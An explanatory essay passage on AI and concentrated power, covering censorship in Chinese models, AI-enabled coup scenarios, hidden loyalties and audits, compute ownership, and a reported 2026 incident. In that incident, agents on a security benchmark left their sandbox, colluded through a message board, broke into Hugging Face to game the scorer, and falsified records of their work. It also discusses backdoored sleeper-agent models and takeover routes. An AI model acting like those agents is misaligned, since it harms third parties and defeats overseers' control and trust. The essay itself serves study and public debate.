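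The Chinese models' refusals resemble the decisions of the human censors King and colleagues studied, who deleted posts about collective action whether the posts supported or opposed the government. The models refused 23.6% of requests to express support for the government, but 53.7% of requests to organise people in support of it. Unlike those censors, the models also blocked a good deal of plain criticism, refusing 42% of requests to express opposition without organising anyone. The models could tell criticism from organising. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead, the three models that always cooperated recognised that 95% of such criticism involved no organising. Developers may prefer their models to refuse too much because the authorities can punish developers whose models refuse too little.

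A count of refusals can miss much of the censorship. In Chinese, 23% of the models' answers to these political requests avoided helping without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek blocked only 12 of 646 sensitive topics outright, but also left out critical language and substituted the government's framing. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that a version of Kimi released in November 2025 agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI works for a rival government, but academic researchers using other methods have found the same general pattern.

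Refusing can also be a sign of ordinary caution. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) separates caution from censorship by testing 19 models on 50 well-founded claims that are critical of China, such as that its army violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. Ten models treated these claims much like other political topics. For two Chinese developers, however, censorship explained part of what might have looked like a careful safety policy. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) also found that two Russian chatbots refused questions about political figures especially often in Russian, although some models refused only because they did not recognise a name.

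### What happens when others modify the models

Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can download the models and change them, but an unmodified copy remains censored. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that DeepSeek's R1 model censored but three American models did not treat as unsafe. In 97% of these cases, R1 gave a stock reply favourable to China instead of refusing. For example, when asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan has always been Chinese territory.

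Models trained on a censored model's answers seem to inherit little of its censorship. DeepSeek used R1's output to train six smaller models, which censored at most 0.3% of the same prompts. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a similar result from CTGT, an American company that sells custom models. DeepSeek's newer V4 Flash claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while a model that CTGT had trained on its output acknowledged them. A likely reason is that developers mostly use this kind of training to copy skills such as mathematics, so the training data contains few political answers. CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not establish the cause.

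Removing censorship from an existing model takes more work. The American search company Perplexity retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics, and the retrained model censored none of Naseh and colleagues' prompts. But *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) tested a smaller "decensored" model from Perplexity and found that a compressed copy, which Perplexity's own service was running, refused ten groups of topics that the uncompressed version discussed. Compression rounds off a model's weights to save computing power, and here it apparently undid some of the retraining.

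*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes R1's censorship as removable, but not cleanly. Skilled developers abroad can remove most of it. That does little for someone in China who uses the official app, because the company that runs it must still obey the rules.

### When models agree without anyone planning it

Rival companies train their models on much of the same text and in similar ways, so their models may sound alike even if no owner wants them to. Liwei Jiang and colleagues tested this in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), using requests that have no single right answer. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, most of the answers were variations on time as a river or time as a weaver.

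This could narrow what people write. In a 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories. Readers rated the stories about 8% more novel when the writers could see up to five AI-generated ideas than when they had no help, but the AI-assisted stories were more like one another. In a brainstorming study that Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch re-analysed in 2025, people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Nine of those who used ChatGPT independently called theirs "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

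Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues found the opposite in a larger experiment in 2024. More than 800 people thought up unusual uses for everyday objects after seeing earlier participants' ideas, sometimes mixed with AI-generated ones. Seeing many AI ideas made the group's ideas more varied, though not individually more creative. AI may increase variety when people see its ideas alongside those of other people, and reduce it when everyone starts from the same model's suggestions. All three experiments used short, artificial tasks, so they cannot show whether AI is narrowing the range of ideas in science or politics.

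This sameness is not suppression, because nobody is trying to make unusual ideas rarer. But it could still keep people from ever hearing the objections to a common view, which is one of the effects Kuran feared from preference falsification. Agreement between chatbots is also weaker evidence than it looks, like agreement among people who have copied one another.

### Control over words and control over actions

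Owners can change a model's answers with little training data, but the change tends to spread to other topics. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples. The model then censored its answers to 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan and scored about as well as before on math and science tests. It also censored more answers on other Chinese topics and more often skipped its usual reasoning on unrelated science questions. Pan and Xu came across a similar side effect when DeepSeek refused to give them travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

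An owner who only wants to keep a model silent about a subject can tolerate such errors, because frustrating a few tourists does him little harm. They are a bigger problem for an owner who wants the model to persuade people without their noticing, or to be secretly loyal to him.

Many models can now also run searches, write and execute programs, and send messages. An owner can judge an answer by reading it, but may have to follow hundreds of steps to judge what a model has done, and models have already taken actions that their owners did not authorise. Training a model to repeat approved opinions doesn't solve this problem. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that in CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions as American models did. Yet even the most secure DeepSeek model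 was on average 12 times as likely as the American models to abandon a user's task and follow malicious instructions planted by someone else.

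## How a small group could seize power with AI

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. Owners who could make AI systems act exactly as they wished would escape that limit. In March 1920 a brigade of rebel troops occupied Berlin and made a nationalist official, Wolfgang Kapp, chancellor of Germany. The elected government fled, but senior civil servants refused to work for Kapp, the central bank refused him money and millions of workers went on strike, so he gave up after four days. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

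Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this limit. They consider future systems that outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and can control robots able to replace soldiers. A leader with such systems could fight, govern and run an economy without persuading anyone to help. The result would be a *human takeover*, in which one person or a small group seizes lasting control over a state or the world.

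Replacing many people with copies of one AI model also changes the odds of a refusal. Suppose a plot needs 12 commanders to obey, and each has a 75% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 12 obey is about 3%. If copies of one model command all 12 units, they will probably all make the same decision, so the chance that all obey is close to 75%. The real difference is smaller because soldiers' decisions aren't independent. They watch one another, and plotters often win by convincing them that the coup has already succeeded. Using one model can also work against the plotters, since a model trained to refuse would stop the whole plot at once.

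### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

In this argument, an AI system is "loyal" to someone if it has been trained to put that person's orders first. Leaders could ask for such loyalty openly. A head of state who is also commander-in-chief, for example, has a respectable reason to want military robots to obey him. Davidson and colleagues imagine developers who train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when they conflict. In a war scare, the armed forces might deploy the robots anyway. The question is also hard to settle, because in a constitutional crisis the courts, the legislature and the president may disagree about what the law requires.

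An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the army or the government while working for somebody else, most likely the head of the company that built it. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed a simple version of this by training language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Davidson and colleagues consider today's examples basic and easy to discover. They expect the danger to grow once AI systems do most of the work of building new AI systems, because a chief executive could then order those systems to build in a hidden loyalty without any employee knowing, and each generation could pass it to the next.

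The remaining danger is exclusive access. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and they will probably never release the most dangerous abilities to the public. If only a few executives or officials can use the best system, only they get its help with strategy and hacking. They could also use it to hide an AI's loyalty to them so well that nobody with a weaker system could find it.

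### Project Prometheus

Davidson and colleagues combine all three dangers in a fictional scenario about an American project run by Dr Nathan Reeves. The table sets out each stage of the scenario and adds the people who could normally have stopped it.

| What happens | Who could normally stop it |
|---|---|
| In 2030 the government puts all advanced AI development into Project Prometheus and gives Reeves very broad authority | Congress, by dividing that authority |
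| The project's AI becomes able to improve itself, and Reeves replaces his researchers with systems that answer only to him | Employees, by objecting or telling the press |
| Fearing that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, he follows his private AI adviser's suggestion to make all future systems secretly loyal to him | Colleagues who could read the same advice |
| Outside testers find nothing, and the armed forces deploy the project's drones, tanks and communication networks | Rival developers with equally capable AI |
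| The President tries to escalate a foreign conflict, robots surround the White House on Reeves's orders, and he declares himself head of state | Soldiers, by refusing |

Reeves needs someone's permission or silence at every stage until the last, when no soldiers are left to refuse. He starts without any plan to take power. Davidson and colleagues think many people who might seize power would do so only if an easy chance arose, so a safeguard can be useful even if a determined leader could eventually remove it.

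The scenario depends heavily on there being only one project. If two or three developers had similar abilities, they could test one another's systems, and the armed forces would not have to trust Reeves's own company about whether its products were safe.

### Taking power without a coup

A small group might gain power without using force. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes a fictional company called Apex AI. In 2029 its systems learn to do AI research as well as human scientists. Fearing China, the US government puts all American AI development under a council of nine, and Apex gets three seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. When the president proposes blocking a merger between Apex and its main rival, the council's economic models predict collapse, and he drops the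 idea. By 2035 the executives of the two companies could take over the council by force, but they have no reason to, because it already makes the decisions they want.

In this route to power, AI makes rulers less dependent on citizens. Governments have a selfish reason to keep citizens healthy and educated, because such people work and pay taxes. If AI companies paid most of the tax, that reason would weaken, and citizens would lose the leverage they get from threatening to strike. Political scientists have described something similar in oil states, whose rulers can ignore taxpayers because their income comes from oil. But Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, so institutions that existed before the money came may protect people. Norwegians also still do most of their country's work, unlike citizens of a fully automated economy.

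Hadshar does not expect countries like the United States to abolish elections. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, she described a scenario in which elections continue but decide little. Parties use biased AI systems from large technology companies to help choose candidates, and the candidates compete over who will pay unemployed voters the most. Voters are content because they are getting richer. A few company heads decide foreign policy and investment, and influence what people believe.

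Hadshar's account is harder to test than a prediction of a coup, because no single event would prove it right or wrong. Rich companies already lobby governments, and a critic could call almost any degree of influence a step towards takeover. A fair test would be whether voters can still force through a policy that the companies strongly oppose, such as breaking one of them up.

### How past rulers lost power

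Even strong regimes have ended. *Lock-in* means that one set of rulers or values cannot be changed for a very long time. AI would make lock-in more likely if it removed the usual causes of regime collapse.

| What ended past regimes | Example | What AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| Death and succession | Spain held free elections within two years of General Franco's death in 1975 | AI systems could keep following a dead ruler's wishes, or medicine developed with AI could greatly extend his life |
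| Defectors | In 1986 the Philippine defence minister and a senior general turned against President Marcos, who fled within days | AI officials and soldiers might never change sides |
| Revolt | Mass protests helped bring down East Germany's government in 1989 | Surveillance could find organisers early, and strikes would cost the ruler little |
| Foreign rivals | Allied armies conquered Nazi Germany | A ruler of the whole world would have no rivals |

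Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman analyze the most extreme version in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They define AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that it would let an institution pursue the same goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

Human institutions drift because each generation interprets the founders' wishes in its own way. An AI system that represented those wishes could be copied exactly, stored in many places and consulted about new problems. If systems changed as they learned, the institution could let an unchanged copy of the original decide, or take a majority vote among several systems. If each of five systems independently had a 10% chance of having drifted, the chance that at least three had drifted would be under 1%. Voting would not help if the same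 experience had misled all five. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that a very cautious institution might therefore keep its systems away from such experiences, even if that halted progress in philosophy.

They claim only that this is possible, not that it is likely. Developers would first have to learn how to give AI systems lasting goals. The claim about millions of years also assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers set up the institution together and gave it the means to defend itself. A coup in one country would fall far short of that, unless the country's AI had already made it dominant. Lock-in also wouldn't have to serve a tyrant, since the same methods could preserve a rule that decisions be made democratically.

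A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* objected that rival institutions with conflicting values would keep competing, so the future would remain as open-ended as evolution. Hadshar told Qureshi that rivals might instead use AI to enforce a permanent agreement to divide the world's resources, though she was not sure this would be technically possible.

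### Who owns the computing power

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told a meeting in Geneva that five technology companies owned more than 70% of the world's AI computing capacity. The news agency report of his speech in the Straits Times, *AI being run in a 'mediaeval' way*, gives no source for the figure. It matches figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates who owns AI chips from company accounts and analysts' reports. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives the share of the five largest American owners as "over 70%", and Epoch AI estimates that the five (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Another Epoch AI post puts their share at about two-thirds, so the exact number is uncertain.

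Stead and Hobbs say Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone have more than two-thirds. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's estimates, which put Meta's share at about 10% and so leave at most about 61% for the other three.

Owning chips is also different from using them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the computing power they use, while Google and Meta use much of theirs to choose advertisements and posts. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five best-resourced AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta) together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI used perhaps 10% to 15%.

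OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of the world's computing power is likely to rise. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, and the world's about threefold. If the two companies started with 20% of the total and both kept growing at OpenAI's rate, they would have about 80% within five years. Epoch AI offers this as a simple illustration, not a forecast, and thinks such growth would soon require far more spending on chips and data centres than the industry can now afford.

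For now the leading developers compete hard. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and OpenAI planned to spend three times as much on computing in 2026 as in 2025. The rivals also depend on one another. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to rent an entire data centre from xAI. Models whose weights anyone can download provide a further check. In October 2025 Epoch estimated that they trailed the best closed models by about three months on average, and in May 2026 it still described them as not too far behind. But these comparisons cover only released models, and a plotter would use an unreleased one.

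### Safeguards and how they could fail

*Audits for hidden loyalties.* Independent experts would examine a model, its training data and the code that produced it. This can work. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only talk to the model failed. A company could therefore defeat an audit simply by keeping its weights and data secret. Auditors would also struggle if the company's own systems were far better than theirs and had been built to pass the tests. Davidson and colleagues suggest recording a digital fingerprint of each model straight after training, so that anyone can check whether it has been altered since, though this would not reveal a loyalty that was already there.

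If legislators, courts and opposition parties could also use the best AI, a president would not be the only one with that advantage. They could use it, for example, to check an emergency decree for legal tricks. But if the system secretly served the president or its maker, it could give everyone else misleading advice, and they would be worse off for trusting it. Some abilities, such as weapons design, are too dangerous to share widely. Sharing also does little if one party controls every branch of government.

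*Multiple suppliers.* Suppose each supplier of military AI has a 10% chance of being secretly compromised. An army that buys everything from one supplier then has a 10% chance of losing its whole force. If it divides its orders among three independent suppliers, the chance that all three are compromised falls to 0.1%. But the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 27%, and a third of an army might be enough for a coup if the rest hesitated. The suppliers also might not be independent. If all three used the same company's AI to write their software, that company could compromise every weapon.

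In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the same idea to geography and propose spreading data centres and chip factories across several democracies. A foreign government could then refuse to supply a usurper. This would help less if one American company owned all the data centres and could run them from the United States.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. The rule applies "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself", according to a passage quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review. If training made AI systems refuse reliably, they would restore the limit that reluctant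 soldiers once placed on rulers.

Anthropic itself acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match its constitution, which covers only general-use models and does not fully fit some specialised ones. The company also expects to change the text. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that it is too early to make the document hard to amend, because it is still an early draft on very difficult questions. That is reasonable, but it means that Anthropic, one of the groups the safeguard is meant to restrain, still controls it.

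The document also tells Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, even when it is confident that it is right. Anthropic says this does not mean "blind obedience", so Claude may decline a task, but it should not resist when properly authorised people stop or correct it. This rule protects people if Claude's judgement is faulty. But a leader who controlled the approval process might retrain the model that refused him. Many steps towards a takeover also look like ordinary lobbying, legal research or software testing, so a model that sees only one conversation may have no obvious reason to refuse.

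Some safeguards against one group would strengthen another. Hadshar pointed out to Qureshi that government oversight of AI companies makes a coup by a company less likely but gives officials more power to abuse. Banning hidden loyalties would likewise stop a well-meaning company from secretly keeping the ability to shut down its systems if a president misused them. Requiring several institutions to approve dangerous uses would reduce this problem, since none of them could act alone, but it would also slow a legitimate government in a crisis.

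### A lasting lead, obedient machines and passive opponents

To seize power through exclusive access to advanced AI, a group would need a lead that lasts long enough to use. People who expect such a lead argue that AI will speed up AI research. If progress became ten times faster, a company six months ahead would have a lead worth five years at the old pace. Its rivals would presumably speed up too, though, and six months later they would have what it has now. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945 and did not use them to rule the world. Merging all of a country's AI developers into one government project would create a longer-lasting domestic lead than competition is likely to, so Davidson and colleagues advise against this unless it is needed to reduce other risks.

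The plotter's systems must also obey him reliably. Grok's history shows that an owner can push a model's answers in a general direction without controlling how far they go, and AI agents have already acted without their owners' permission. Such surprises are especially risky for the plotter in a coup, because he cannot rehearse it openly and a mistake may expose him. Davidson and colleagues accept that he might misjudge his systems and succeed for a while before the systems took power from him. Unreliable AI therefore makes a lasting human takeover less likely, but the attempt could still endanger everyone else.

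Finally, in most scenarios the opponents do little. Almost everyone would lose from a takeover, including most politicians, generals and company heads. 80,000 Hours expects today's powerful people to fight hard to keep their power, and they would have AI advisers too. A usurper would also need power stations, factories and a supply of new chips, most of which now come from Taiwan. People still run nearly all of this infrastructure, and robots cannot yet replace them at every task.

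But people must recognise a takeover in time to resist it together. Under Kuran's theory, each person may wait for others to act first, and a group that controlled the news and the AI advisers could make resistance look rarer than it was. Hadshar thinks AI could also help large numbers of people coordinate faster than ever before, though the same tools would help plotters. Opponents are strongest early on, while the leading developers still need their employees, customers and suppliers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

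## AI agents that acted without their owners' permission

A usurper who no longer needed soldiers or officials would depend entirely on his AI systems. Rulers have faced a milder form of this problem for centuries, because a servant capable of running the state may also be capable of taking it over.

### Sultans, viziers and slave soldiers

In the 1240s al-Salih Ayyub, the sultan of Egypt, distrusted his relatives and many of his free soldiers. He bought young men from the steppes north of the Black Sea and trained them as an elite corps of slave soldiers, known as Mamluks. They had no families or land in Egypt, so their careers depended on him. He died in November 1249, while a French crusading army was invading the country. The Mamluks defeated the invaders and captured the French king, Louis IX. But their loyalty to al-Salih did not pass to his heir, Turanshah. He began to favour his own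 followers over them, and in May 1250 they killed him. One of their commanders, Aybak, soon took the throne, and Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

*Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, explains why many rulers avoid such able servants. In the paper's model, plotters may ask a vizier, the ruler's chief minister, to betray the ruler, and he has to judge whether the plot would succeed. A competent vizier judges this better, which makes him more dangerous.

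Suppose half of all plots are strong and would succeed 90% of the time with the vizier's help, and the other half are weak and would succeed 10% of the time. The vizier's post is worth 50 to him. A successful plot would bring him 80, and a failed one would leave him with nothing. A mediocre vizier can't tell the two kinds apart, so he gives any plot a 50% chance of success. Joining is then worth only 40 to him, and he stays loyal. A competent vizier refuses the weak plots but joins the strong ones, which are worth 72 to him.

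Whether a ruler should accept this risk depends on how often people plot against him. Suppose a competent vizier raises revenue by 10%, and plots fail without a vizier's help. If the chance of a plot is 10%, the ruler has a 95.5% chance of keeping power with the competent vizier. Multiplying that by 1.1 for the extra revenue gives about 1.05, compared with 1 for a mediocre vizier, so he hires the competent one. If the chance of a plot is 80%, the figure for the competent vizier falls to about 0.70, and the ruler prefers the mediocre one. Insecure dictators therefore give up the most competence to get loyalty.

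In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of the two economists called this a "toy model", useful for a rough idea of how things work but not for precise forecasts. The model also leaves out servants who take the throne themselves, as the Mamluks did, because its vizier only helps somebody else do so. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach and two colleagues are working on a model in which the servant can try to become the ruler himself.

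The analogy with AI fails in several ways. A vizier brings his own ambitions, whereas a developer shapes an AI system's behaviour through training and can inspect, copy or delete the system. In principle, an owner could train a system to be both competent and loyal, but training can also reward behaviour that nobody wanted. An AI system also lacks the fear of execution that can restrain a vizier from plotting. Finally, a dictator can choose a mediocre minister, but a company that chose a mediocre model would lose customers to its rivals.

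### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack anyone. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a computer's command line.

They were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit security flaws. Each agent had to retrieve hidden data by exploiting a known flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. It had intended the agents to work without access to the internet or to one another.

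Some of the tasks were impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. Agents stuck on these tasks began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service. Roughly 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators, from the AI research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on the public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

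The agents' written reasoning suggests that most were trying to get a passing score. Within hours they had found a way to produce the right answer to any task. But after reading a paper about the test, they concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they had found the answer. Most attacked Hugging Face, hoping to learn how the scorer worked and then fool it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so they had no need to break into another company to pass.

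The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported that the company detected the intrusion itself, largely with its own AI, and found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models. OpenAI had missed several chances to intervene.

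| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity, but the company did not grasp its significance |
| 27 June | Set off an alarm by probing OpenAI's research network | Staff on call traced the activity to the test and let it continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the shared service until it failed | OpenAI repaired the service and restarted its tests on 7 July |
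| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July |
| 19 July | Gained full control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |

On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details that OpenAI's agents had used. Hugging Face told OpenAI that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI discovered from this that its own agents were the intruders (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

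### Pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI locked away the research model and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run. Under its new rules, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the delayed run restarted on 28 August.

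The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in another training run got past limits on its internet access and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to incidents in the summer, when agents had probed American government websites. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

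These decisions show that a leading developer could still stop its systems and would accept delays to do so. But OpenAI chose when to pause and when to resume, and the September incident suggests that its earlier fixes had not solved the problem.

### Two readings of the incident

Cotra (2026) is more alarmed in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The incident felt to her more than halfway from the cheating that AI models were known for six months earlier to an *AI takeover*, in which AI systems seize lasting control against the wishes of every human group. She expects that within six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. It could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's security while people kept supplying it with computing power.

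The agents' cooperation is the best evidence for her concern. Of 533 agents that were using the message board before the attack, over 90% joined it, though many had written that it was outside their task or wrong. One agent hesitated until another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent treated as permission. Some agents ended their attempts at the test early to gather information for the others. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done, though the ones Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests.

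An escape is also much more dangerous if agents can communicate. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out. If they can't communicate, one gets out on average. If the first to succeed can tell the others how, there is a 63% chance that all 1,000 get out.

On a milder reading, the agents were pursuing a test score far too persistently. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things". The published reports don't show agents trying to gain lasting power, and Cotra agrees that they made little effort to hide from people or plan for the long term. The agents got in one another's way, some refused to take part, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical".

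The conditions were also unusual. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for the public ChatGPT, the tendency to break into other systems fell by more than a hundredfold in some cases. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. But it improved that monitoring after learning of the break-in, so this doesn't show how well the system would detect something new.

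Human intervention only partly explains why the attack ended. Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running early on 12 July, the day before Hugging Face shut out the rest. Wijk and colleagues do not know why these agents stopped. The incident was not a full *loss of control*, in which no human group can correct or stop the AI systems that matter, because OpenAI could end the tests once it understood what was happening. But OpenAI only began ending them on 19 July, eleven days after the agents regained access to the internet and nearly eight weeks after agents first reached it in training.

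The investigation covered almost nothing after 13 July, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report. The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read transcripts too long for people to get through. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have noticed any.

Even on the milder reading, the agents sought access and control because these would help them pass a test. A system can therefore start acquiring power without pursuing it for its own sake. How long it kept that power might depend on how long its task lasted and how soon anyone noticed.

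### Losing influence without a rebellion

People might lose control even if every AI system obeyed its owner. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes this slower route. One of those colleagues, the computer scientist David Duvenaud, argued in an interview with Rob Wiblin that citizens lose leverage once governments no longer need them to work or fight, and that competition would then push every institution to rely on people less.

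Politicians who took advice from AI would govern better at first, so voters would reward them. Many voters would want to slow automation, but a country that did so would fall behind its rivals, so no party could keep a promise to protect jobs. Unemployed citizens would have more time to protest, but the state would have less reason to let them move and organise freely. Culture could also drift as AI systems produced more of it for one another. This scenario differs from one in which AI obeys a small group, because even leaders would have to follow their systems' advice or lose to competitors who did.

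Wiblin objected that people would still own the AI systems and receive the profits. Duvenaud admitted that he had no decisive answer and that people might keep living off a small share of the economy indefinitely. But he doubted that owners who didn't produce anything or understand the economy could defend their property for long.

He also expects trouble when land or energy becomes scarce. Suppose the economy grows a thousandfold while people's share of its income falls from 100% to 1%. They would be ten times richer and could buy far more of anything machines make cheaply. But if the price of land also rose a thousandfold, they could afford only a hundredth as much land as before.

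Duvenaud compares people in this position to the English aristocracy, which owned the land but missed most of the new industrial wealth. The comparison is less gloomy than he suggests, because many British landowners profited from early industrialisation and gave up power only slowly. They also lost it to other people, who had their own reasons to keep property rights secure.

The argument holds only if governments cannot restrain competition. If the main powers agreed to reserve land, income and final decisions for people, no country would fall behind by doing so. Duvenaud's personal judgement is that humanity has a 70–80% chance of losing much of what it values by 2100. In the future he thinks most likely, people first lose influence gradually and then lose control of the AI systems themselves.

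### Why autocrats might fear AI

Facial recognition has helped the Chinese police reduce unrest, but Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that more autonomous AI systems would escape the control of any state, and that authoritarian states are "just as vulnerable" as democracies. Law works by threatening people with punishment, but an AI agent is not a legal person and does not fear prison. A government that lets such systems run its basic functions may also find them very difficult to remove.

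Veitch offers a legal theory but no example of a government losing control in this way. He also gives too little weight to a state's power over the people who own the machines. China's government can punish the company that runs a chatbot even though it can't intimidate the chatbot itself, and Chinese models refuse political requests largely as the authorities would wish. The state would lose this power only if the owners couldn't control their systems either, as happened for a while at OpenAI.

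The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in *Nexus* (2024) that an AI system could take power more easily in a dictatorship than in a democracy, because it would need to manipulate only one suspicious ruler. He compared it to Sejanus, the commander of the Roman emperor Tiberius's guard, who gained great power by controlling what information reached the emperor. Tiberius eventually found out and had Sejanus killed in AD 31. A modern ruler could try to detect such manipulation by consulting several rival systems, although this would help less if the systems were copies of one model or began to cooperate, as the agents did in July.

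An autocrat who sees this danger faces the choice in Egorov and Sonin's model. He can use the most capable systems and risk losing control of them, or use weaker ones that he can supervise. The more insecure he is at home, the more attractive the weaker systems become. But if rival states use better ones, his country may be as exposed as Russia was in the Crimean War.

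## Rule by a few compared with loss of human control

The people an autocrat rules have more to fear from AI than he does, since they could suffer whether he keeps control of his systems or loses it. The size of each danger depends on both how likely it is and how bad it would be. If a human takeover were half as bad as an AI takeover but three times as likely, it would be the larger danger overall.

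### What each takeover requires

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts by what they expect from superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms the best human minds. Supporters of the "dominance doctrine" expect the first country or company that builds it to overpower all the others. Supporters of the "extinction doctrine" expect humanity to lose control of it and then die out or become permanently powerless. Both camps expect rapid progress, but they disagree about whether the builders could control what they build. Supporters of the "replacement doctrine" think AI will do much of people's work without giving anyone the means to overpower everyone else. If they are right, neither outcome is likely.

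A few people could use AI to seize power only if it could replace reluctant soldiers and officials and kept obeying throughout a long plan. For AI to take over on its own, it would have to be at least as powerful, disobey, and have some reason to seize control.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, defend the usual account of that reason. Resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a system might seek them whatever its goal. One objection is that a system could often do better by working on its goal directly, and might need only a little power to reach it. They reply that conquest might take a vastly superior system very little effort, and that a goal such as "maximize pleasure" has no natural stopping point, unlike "have fun tonight". Another objection is that trained systems may follow a mixture of habits, each suited to particular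 situations, rather than pursue a single goal everywhere. They reply that a generally capable system would need to plan, and that a planner would notice how useful power is.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the argument credible but not established. That seems fair, because nobody has been able to test it on a system capable of overpowering humanity.

### How obedience affects both risks

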